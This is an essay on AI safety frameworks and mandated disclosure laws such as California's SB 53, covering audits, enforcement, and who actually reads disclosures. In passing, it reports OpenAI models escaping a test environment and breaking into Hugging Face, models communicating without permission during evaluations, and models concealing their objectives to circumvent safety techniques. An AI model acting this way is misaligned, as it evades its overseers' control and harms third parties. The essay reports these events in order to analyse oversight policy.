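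One is a specification gap between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes firms disclose. People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need some way to search the dataset, but AB 2013 requires only a general summary of it. Safety frameworks have a similar gap. Legislators can't use a description of a developer's approach to testing to judge whether its models are acceptably safe. They would need the test results and some reason to trust the tests. System cards help supply the results, but they do much less to show that the tests can be trusted.

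There is also an enforcement gap between what the law requires and what anyone does to ensure compliance. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency take as their model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. SB 53 looks stronger than AB 2013 on enforcement. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and would probably rely on a general law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 names the attorney general and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general can't check a developer's security practices by buying a product and testing it, as a food inspector can.

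The impact gap arises when accurate information fails to change conduct, because readers do not act on it or managers do not respond to them. Inspection alone does not close this gap. If an auditor finds that a developer ignored its framework, nothing will change unless somebody penalises the developer or takes their business elsewhere. Inspection is best suited to the enforcement gap, and it can narrow the specification gap if inspectors may ask for more than the developer chose to publish.

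### Proposals that go beyond publication

The independent audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have started in 2030, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois has since adopted yearly audits, which begin in 2028.

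An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor has to check. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its 2026 proposal for a federal law, ARI distinguishes compliance (whether the developer followed its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework was good enough to begin with). ARI notes that current state laws do not guarantee adequacy. An auditor who checks only compliance could therefore give a clean report to a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

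ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards and to check both compliance and adequacy itself. Some government teams would test models, and others would examine safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams supervise the largest banks. The two complement each other because testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination can reveal that the developer never ran the test. Private auditors could later help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy. ARI thinks no healthy market in such auditors exists yet. That is a concern for Illinois, where auditors must be ready in just over a year.

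Two leading developers have also asked for more than disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The incident exposed a limit of disclosure at release, because the harm came before any release. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might still be needed.

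Anthropic's position has moved further. In 2025 it wanted regulation to stay "lightweight and flexible". In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

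Stanton thinks legislation could become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. Support from developers makes it harder to argue that inspection is unworkable, but a company gives up little by endorsing a principle before anyone has drafted the bill.

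Embedded evaluators, who would get roughly the same access as employees, are the part of this agenda that developers have begun to try voluntarily. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour and has an obvious interest in the idea, welcomed it in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and to report their findings publicly.

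Inspection of this kind works best when the developer has already made specific commitments. Inspection without published standards is also dangerous. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, so outsiders cannot judge either the developer or the government. The arguments for inspection therefore mostly support using it alongside publication.

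### Whether binding promises lead developers to promise less

Suppose a developer normally gives outside evaluators four weeks with each new model but expects to miss that target for one release in ten. If its framework promises four weeks, and the state always notices a miss and imposes the maximum fine, the developer will pay an average of $100,000 in fines per release. If the framework promises "appropriate time" instead, the expected fine is close to zero. The developer may treat evaluators the same way under either wording, but readers learn less from the vaguer version, and the attorney general can enforce almost nothing in it.

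For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, $100,000 is too little to explain much. A precise promise could cost the company far more if it had to delay a release to keep the promise, or if someone used a broken promise as evidence in a different lawsuit. Shen and colleagues describe this last problem under AB 2013, where a developer that admits to training on copyrighted work invites a copyright suit, so it may rationally prefer the small penalty for not disclosing.

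The higher fines some critics want would make each promise more credible, but they would also encourage vaguer promises. A $10 million maximum would raise the expected cost of the four-week promise to $1 million per release, giving developers more reason to write "appropriate time" instead. Minimum standards avoid this trade-off because a developer cannot escape them by writing less. That is a good reason to prefer something like ARI's federal proposal over SB 53 with larger penalties.

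Vague wording can also protect a company in court. The medical laboratory LabMD challenged the FTC's powers in a case that Hartzog and Solove discuss in a later article. In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order demanded reasonable data security without specifying what that meant. The government wrote the vague text in that case, but a developer accused of breaking an equally vague framework could make a similar argument. Ambiguous wording has already featured in a dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

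Firms can also make a disclosure useless by putting too much in it. Shen and colleagues note that after food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A developer could likewise declare that any of its models might be dangerous and attach the same general safeguards to all of them. Although nobody could call this declaration false, it would not help readers identify which model to worry about.

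Publication could also expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, although developers can redact these. This risk is a reason not to publish sensitive details, but developers could still show them to an inspector. ARI's proposal, for instance, would have developers report to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and would keep most of the information confidential.

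The usual reply to the worry about vagueness is that readers will punish it. A reader who sees one developer commit to four weeks and another to "appropriate time" should suspect the second of planning to do less, much as buyers in the unravelling argument suspect a silent seller. Amodei offers some evidence that such pressure can work. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

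Engineers whom several laboratories want to hire have leverage that ordinary customers lack. But this account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story. It also concerns practices the recruits had heard about, which may have had little to do with the wording of a framework. Readers also can't punish vagueness very effectively if every developer is vague.

The worry is at least testable. METR's December 2025 count of policies with capability thresholds and halting conditions provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. If the duty backfires, developers covered by the law should replace numbers, deadlines and triggers with general language, especially in the promises they are most likely to break, and developers not covered should not. If covered developers kept their precise commitments or added new ones, that would be evidence against the worry. Some developers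 have weakened commitments, but competition or a changed view of the risks could also explain that.

Comparing a developer's published framework with its internal rules would help to separate these explanations. If the internal rules stayed precise while the framework became vague, fear of enforcement or exposure would be the likelier cause. If both became weaker, the developer probably wanted more freedom for other reasons. An auditor in Illinois with access to the internal rules could make this comparison from 2028.

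## Who reads mandated disclosures in other fields

Readers can punish a vague promise only if they have read it. Researchers have found that people very rarely read privacy policies, software licences and company filings. But the few readers of company filings include rival firms and the US tax authority, which can affect a company far more than an ordinary customer can.

### Consumers

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long an American would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Among 75 popular sites, the median policy had 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor estimated that a typical user visited 1,462 different sites a year. At ten minutes each, reading their policies would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, and America's 221 million users would together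 need about 54 billion hours. Valuing time at work at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it, they put the total cost at $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion for the entire American online advertising market.

The number of sites is the least certain part of this estimate. McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts, and they assumed that people kept visiting new sites at about the same rate all year. That probably overstates the number, but even a third of the total would be about 80 hours a year. Skimming would still take an estimated 154 hours a year, based on an online test in which participants took a little over six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy.

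In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They found that only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the software licence agreement.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail for 66 of these companies' sites in January 2007. The data came from households that let a research company record every page they opened. Each software company posted its licence but did not make buyers agree to it at checkout, so opening it was a choice. Shoppers opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to retailers. Half of them left the licence within 29 seconds, although the average one would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. Of 3,534 shoppers who had begun to pay, only six opened the licence. In 148,552 visits to software sites, only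 three shoppers looked up licence terms on any of 25 popular review and news sites.

People say they read far more than this. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of law students in which 4% of those who shopped online said they generally read the contracts, and another in which 60% of students claimed to read or skim at least parts of them. Surveys that ask people whether they read a disclosure may therefore overstate how many do.

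Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people would notice outrageous terms. They asked 543 people, undergraduates in a communications class according to the blogger Jeff Sovern, to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three quarters chose a quick way to join that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all participants (98%) missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

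Students in a class exercise had little at stake, and some may have assumed that no court would enforce such a clause. But Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a similar result from a 2022 repeat with 500 people aged 50 and over, most of whom accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball. In the first experiment, the few who refused the terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading the terms may have led them to refuse, or suspicious people may read for longer.

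Making disclosures shorter or more prominent would probably not increase readership much. In Obar's 2016 summary of the experiment, one participant called it "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages" when the site offered something more interesting. Bakos and colleagues similarly concluded in 2014 that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding a licence, since finding one online takes almost no effort. People who won't spend a minute on terms that bind them personally are unlikely to read an AI developer's safety framework.

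### Investors, rivals and the tax authority

Company filings are more likely to be read, because investors can lose money by ignoring them. Public companies in the United States file their annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them on EDGAR, a free online database whose servers log every request.

In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Loughran and McDonald used the logs for 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its release. That count covers the filing day and the day after, according to the passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018). The median company had nine requests on its filing day. Loughran and McDonald took this as a sign that investors generally don't do fundamental research into the businesses behind shares.

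That conclusion goes further than a download log can support. The log records which computer address requested which document and when, but not whether anyone read it or what they did next. Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that it also misses people who got the same information from a company's website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. One request may come from an analyst who then advises hundreds of clients.

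Researchers must also separate people from programs. Loughran and McDonald treat any address with at least fifty downloads in a day as a robot, according to the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*, the page where they share their data. Together with other filters, this rule cuts more than 15 billion records to about 220 million. If an investment bank's staff all share one address, the rule could discard all their requests. The count of 28.4 is therefore probably too low, and it may miss professional readers in particular. Still, even ten times as many requests would indicate a small audience for a listed company.

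The log has an advantage over a survey because researchers can sometimes use it to identify the readers. The SEC hides the last part of each IP address, but researchers can still recognise an organisation that owns a whole block of addresses. *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) identified 579 companies this way and recorded how often each opened its competitors' filings between 2004 and 2015.

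Companies read the filings of competitors they might buy or imitate. When a company's reading of a rival's filings was one standard deviation higher, its odds of acquiring that rival the following year were more than 50% higher. Companies also tended to move their spending on research and equipment closer to that of the rivals they read about, while making their products more distinct from those rivals' products. Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, has said that he read Amazon's and Apple's annual reports when he wanted to understand those companies in depth.

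A company that has already decided to buy a rival will study its filings, so these results don't prove that reading caused the purchases. They do show that people with a large decision to make find the filings worth opening. Bernard and colleagues also have evidence that companies read more when they have more at stake. When budget cuts from 2011 to 2013 reduced investment opportunities for US government contractors, the companies that depended most on government work cut back on reading rivals' filings more than other companies did.

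The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, also reads company filings. According to the finance magazine CFO, the researchers who discovered this identified the agency from its partly hidden internet addresses and received no data from it. *IRS Monitoring of Tax Disclosures* (2014), a summary of their working paper by the law firm Parker Poe, reports that the agency paid most attention to large companies, companies with foreign profits and companies with signs of tax avoidance. The agency's downloads dropped sharply at lunchtime, which suggests that people rather than programs were requesting the documents.

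The published version of *IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) examined two rule changes. An accounting standard called FIN 48 made companies disclose more about their taxes to the public, and the IRS then read more of their filings. Later, a tax form called Schedule UTP made companies give the IRS more information privately, and it read fewer of their public filings. Companies also began to publish more about their taxes, perhaps because they had less to hide from the IRS.

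So an official may read a public document mainly because nothing better is available. California's attorney general has mostly the published text to work from, while Europe's AI Office has little reason to study the published summaries because it receives developers' unredacted frameworks.

These studies suggest that company filings have a small and largely professional readership, and that some readers have money at stake or hold legal power. Researchers can't tell exactly how much of the readership is professional, because they can identify a large company from its IP address but not a retired investor at home. The newest data in these studies are from 2015, before people could ask a chatbot to summarise a filing. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* page now offers logs from May 2020 to June 2025, which could show how reading has changed. These logs leave out the SEC's own searches, so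 they can't show how much the regulator reads.

### Whether a few attentive readers can protect the rest

Some legal scholars think low reading rates matter little, because a few careful customers can protect all the others. If a seller can't tell who reads the contract, it must offer everyone terms good enough to keep the customers who do. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied this "informed minority" argument to contracts in 1979, extending work by Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz on how bargain hunters keep prices down for other shoppers. According to *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, the drafters of a set of model principles for software contracts expected better disclosure to help create such a minority.

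Whether the argument works depends on how many customers read the terms and how much it costs to satisfy them. Suppose a company sells 1,000 copies of a program at $100 each, and the copies cost almost nothing to produce. Including a year of technical support in the licence would cost $20 per copy, or $20,000 in all. If the licence leaves support out, every customer who reads it will buy elsewhere. With only one such reader, the company loses $100 in sales but saves $20,000 by leaving support out. Including support is more profitable only if more than 200 customers read the licence. In general, the share of customers who read must exceed the extra cost per sale of the better terms divided by the profit per sale under the worse terms.

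Bakos and colleagues did this calculation in 2009 with prices from real support contracts and also found that about 20% of shoppers would need to read the terms. In Schwartz and Wilde's own illustration, it was between 20% and 30%. Only about 0.1% of shoppers opened a licence, roughly 200 times too few. The cost of support only roughly approximates the cost of good terms in general, but the gap is so wide that a better estimate would hardly matter. So few readers could protect other customers only on terms that cost the seller less than ten cents on a $100 program.

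Schwartz has since moved away from relying on customers to read. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, which he wrote with Ian Ayres, rejects as unworkable the ideal that customers have a duty to read. It proposes that sellers put unexpected, unfavourable terms in a standard warning box or lose the right to enforce them. The article also describes how the company PC Pitstop hid an offer of money in its licence and waited four months for anyone to claim the $1,000 prize.

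Software sellers treat customers better than this might suggest. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of 647 licences in which most were harsher on customers than the law's default rules, but many were better than the legal minimum. Even if nobody reads a licence beforehand, a seller may worry about its reputation, because customers find out what the licence says when something goes wrong. This offers little reassurance about catastrophic risks, because people would learn of a broken promise only after the disaster.

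Far fewer readers can make a difference with company filings, because each may control far more than $100. An investor who trades on what is in a report moves the share price for everyone, including people who never open it. *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* (2019) found that investors were less surprised by companies' earnings when people had downloaded more of their filings beforehand. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* describes a study in which prices reacted faster to changes in annual reports when investors downloaded the current and previous year's reports together, presumably to compare them. Here, reading by a minority seems to affect everyone else, though a more accurate share price doesn't by itself make a company behave better.

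Powerful readers may also have different interests from the people they are supposed to protect. A rival that studies a company's filings to buy the company or copy it does nothing for that company's customers. Clayton Gillette, a contracts scholar cited by Bakos and colleagues, saw this as the hardest problem for the informed minority argument, since customers who read a contract may prefer different terms from those who don't. Too few people may also read because they expect others to do it.

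The argument also fails if a firm can satisfy its attentive customers separately. A seller can keep harsh terms in its standard contract and relax them for anyone who complains. An AI developer would find this harder to do with the safety of the model itself, because everyone is exposed to the same model. But it could satisfy a large customer with private guarantees about reliability or data security, which would not help people harmed by someone else's misuse of the model.

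A few readers with legal power can be enough to hold a developer to its promises, but only if the penalty is large enough. Even if the attorney general is certain to notice a breach, a $1 million fine gives a developer a financial reason to keep a promise only if keeping it costs less than $1 million.

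## Who reads frontier safety frameworks

The clearest evidence of close reading of frontier safety frameworks comes from researchers, who have little direct power over developers. Most officials with that power began enforcing the new laws only in 2026 or will begin in 2027. Employees are the main group that can both check a framework and influence the developer, because they can compare the text with what happens at work and are hard to replace.

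The SEC's server logs show how often people open a company's filings. AI developers post frameworks on their own websites, so only they can see the traffic, and outsiders have to infer readership from people's publications, demands and lawsuits. This method is more likely to detect readers who write for a living. It would miss an underwriter or civil servant who reads every framework carefully and never mentions it in public.

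### Regulators and legislators

The European Union's AI Office has more formal power than any other reader. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send it their unredacted frameworks, and any updates, within five business days. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself, tell a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines.

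The deadline ensures only that the office receives the framework. An official might compare it with the previous version and object to a weaker threshold, or might just file it. The office deals with developers largely in private, so outsiders would learn of an objection mainly from a fine or a change in the next framework.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and confidential risk summaries, while the attorney general enforces the law. From 2027, SB 53 requires the office to publish a yearly report on incidents and the attorney general to publish one on what whistleblowers have reported. Neither report has to assess the frameworks. The state's lawyers do pay some attention to what developers promise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the lawsuit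 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no frameworks to enforce yet.

Officials also need to read the right document. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* (2026) page lists its Responsible Scaling Policy beside a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet California's law. The introduction to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February describes the policy as "our voluntary framework". Outside researchers and commentators have mostly studied the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the attorney general would presumably hold Anthropic to the compliance document. A watchdog could therefore catch Anthropic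 breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy that the state cannot enforce.

Legislators have probably been the most consequential readers so far. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation around the world, including California's. A legislature that finds a useful practice in one company's framework can require every large developer to address it.

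A single member of Congress has much less power. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about unusual activity in its evaluation environments, where developers test models. He found the company's reply incomplete. OpenAI then disclosed that one of its teams had noticed models communicating without permission as early as late May, and that nobody had escalated it. Casar used this disclosure to press Anthropic again on whether it or the testing company Irregular had noticed anything odd before 23 July.

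That exchange concerned incidents. A framework would have given Casar less to work with, because a promise to monitor models "appropriately" doesn't suggest an obvious question for competitors the way a dated event at one company does. A single member of Congress also can't force a company to answer, because subpoenas generally need the support of a committee or its chair.

### Researchers, watchdogs and journalists

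SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, has published the most detailed record of how it read the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18%. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a manager who dislikes a score can see what to fix.

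SaferAI graded what companies had written and warned that written commitments may not match practice. A developer could therefore raise its score by improving the text without changing its safeguards, and a developer with good but undocumented safeguards would score badly.

METR compares frameworks without grading them. It first published its comparison in August 2024, and the December 2025 version quotes developers on each topic alongside the matching passages of the European Code and SB 53. This makes some differences easy to see. Anthropic's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Both companies count as having a frontier safety policy, but a reader worried about pandemics would learn very little from Cohere's.

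The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reads frameworks as part of a wider assessment, the AI Safety Index. One of the index's 33 indicators, which cover six areas, records how developers respond to proposed laws. For example, the institute noted that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, argued that the bill's reporting requirements could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023, is broader still. It scores developers' disclosures on topics such as training data and computing power, so a company's result depends only partly on its framework.

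Government officials who never open a framework may still read a summary of one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, reviewed developers' risk management and found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, so it is much more likely to reach a minister than a developer's website is, but it makes no policy recommendations.

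These groups of readers overlap a good deal. Malcolm Murray, the second author of SaferAI's study, also led a chapter of the international assessment. Its writing group included Scott Singer, who co-wrote an analysis of SB 53, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. So several publications about frameworks may reflect the views of one small community of specialists, who might overlook the same problems.

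Developers pay attention to this community. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, eight are among the industry reviewers of the international assessment. Companies in general seem less interested in researchers' opinions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines what 200 of the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks. The researchers emailed 173 of the companies to invite corrections and missing documents, and only 16 replied.

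Reviewing a draft takes a developer very little effort, though, and doesn't require it to change anything. Researchers put pressure on developers mostly by affecting their reputations. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Researchers can also help readers who have more power. A regulator can look for gaps that recur across companies, and a business that builds on a developer's model can estimate what risks it might inherit.

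Watchdog groups can do something similar with revisions. The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, tracks changes to companies' AI policies, and it raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Unless somebody compares the old and new versions, most readers will know only what the developer tells them about the changes.

Journalists matter for the same reason. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, and *Fortune* covered the change. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar in Hawaii, then complained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company had eliminated guardrails against misinformation. He cited *Fortune*, not the framework. The edit thus reached a critic who had a legal use for it, but in a simpler and harsher form. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under this framework, which is not the same as removing every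 protection against misinformation.

### Rival developers

Competitors seem to read one another's frameworks, since some passages are similar. Anthropic's threshold for dangerous weapons covers help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers help for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later framework uses "Critical Capability Thresholds".

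Developers may have copied one another's frameworks, but the similarities may also exist because developers consult some of the same experts, METR proposed the basic design, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to cover the same topics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, also published its own comparison of common elements in 2024, so the companies were at least discussing one another's frameworks.

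Developers could improve their frameworks by borrowing from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for the highest-scoring company. A developer would also find it harder to call a commitment impractical once a rival had adopted it.

A rival's framework can also give a developer a reason to do less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". A developer needs to know what its rivals are doing to apply a clause like OpenAI's,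 which gives it a strong reason to read their frameworks and system cards.

Such clauses have a sensible rationale. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful developer that holds back a similar one may lose customers without making anybody safer. But each company can use the others' behaviour as an excuse. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

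For example, suppose that a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task, and that every developer promises extra safeguards for a model that raises the chance by at least five percentage points. Each new model raises it by three points over the best model already available. If developers compare each new model with that one, none crosses the threshold, even though the novice's chance reaches 16% after five releases. If they instead compare each model with the original 1%, the second release crosses the threshold.

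The frameworks in METR's comparison differ on this point. OpenAI measures biological and chemical risk against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A competitor's release does not change either baseline. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a similar model from another company could make Meta's appear less dangerous. A fixed threshold solves only part of the problem, because OpenAI can keep the threshold and still relax the safeguards attached to it.

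Even specialists can misjudge these clauses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person at Anthropic who led the February 2026 rewrite, notes that the policy had always warned Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers did not, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new version, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

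These outsiders may have overlooked the warning, or they may have read it and not expected Anthropic to use it. Either way, they relied on a promise that was weaker than they thought. An attentive reader needs to know both where to find an escape clause and how the company's managers interpret it.

GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI's researchers worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also hoped that rivals would adopt the new policy's Risk Reports and its Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work. What rivals do next would be fairly good evidence of why they read Anthropic's framework, because a company looking for better methods would copy the reports, while one looking for an excuse would copy only the weaker commitments.

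### Insurers, investors and large customers

Insurers should be ideal readers of safety frameworks because they lose money when a client causes harm, employ people to assess risk, and can charge careless clients more. This reasoning applies poorly to catastrophic AI risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

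Insurers cap what they will pay for losses of that size, which removes most of their incentive to encourage prevention. Suppose an accident costing $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a better safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. An insurer that had capped its payout at $500 million would save only $250,000 a year, so it could not profitably offer the developer a larger annual discount than that.

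An insurer can also refuse the risk. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An underwriter who adds such an exclusion does not need to read a framework. An underwriter who covers a developer can ask for private documents, as Europe's AI Office can, and may find the published version of little use. Insurers could still influence smaller and more frequent harms, such as data breaches, where a developer's security promises might affect the premium.

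Investors have been able to read Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned sale of shares, since 26 October. Its risk factors contain 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read.

Some of this text bears directly on safety frameworks. Nolan reports a warning that Anthropic's models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An investor who read this would have good reason to ask how much Anthropic still trusts the tests its framework relies on.

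The long description on the cover of the S-1 explains Anthropic's public benefit purpose and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who can elect a majority of the board. It doesn't name the Responsible Scaling Policy. Where a company puts its safety promises matters legally, because people who buy newly issued shares can generally sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration document, usually without having to show that they read it. The airline passengers who sued over privacy policies had no comparable advantage. If a developer repeated its framework's commitments in a securities filing, its investors could have much stronger grounds to sue than its customers do.

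Professional investors seem to look mainly for other things. Before the filing appeared, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic on factors such as supplier dependence and governance. On governance, its analysts wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. The answers would help a reader work out who could overrule a safety decision, but not whether the decision would be a good one.

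In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing with safety in mind and thought it understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow its development unilaterally. His ten main conclusions do not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy. He called such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, with a few parts that deserve attention.

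Investors in other companies have less information. Saeri and colleagues note that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee found American companies' disclosures about AI risk "uneven and inconsistent". In their own study, 85% of companies that develop general-purpose AI publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. They sampled only listed companies, which left out several leading developers.

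One public investor, New York City's comptroller Mark Levine, urged Anthropic in October 2026 to pause its share sale and first resolve concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, as Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports. Levine wanted a full and transparent answer to concerns that Anthropic had raised, so he had paid attention to the company's statements about risk, though not necessarily to its framework.

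Levine oversees $330 billion in pension funds, according to BFM Bourse's *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais*. Anthropic had contacted him by 16 October, the same week as his letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The company still published its prospectus ten days later.

The city's stake in Anthropic was below $10 million, according to a CNBC report cited in *纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. That was at most 0.0005% of the company at the valuation of about $2 trillion that Anthropic hoped for. Buying more shares would not give the city much control, because under the structure in the S-1, a single share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the trust elects most of the directors. Investors' main leverage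 is therefore to refuse to buy or to offer a lower price.

A large customer can have more influence, but may want something quite different from what safety advocates want. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 of lost or delayed sales because of the dispute.

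The disagreement was about terms of use, not Anthropic's safety framework, but it still gives some reason to doubt that government contracts will reward cautious developers. Like Gillette's contract readers, this customer had its own interests, and it used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions.

### Employees and plaintiffs

A developer's employees are the only readers who can routinely check a framework against daily practice. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's framework wrote that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". The requirements could have had this effect only if some employees acted on them. The remark also suggests that faithfully following a poor framework can waste effort.

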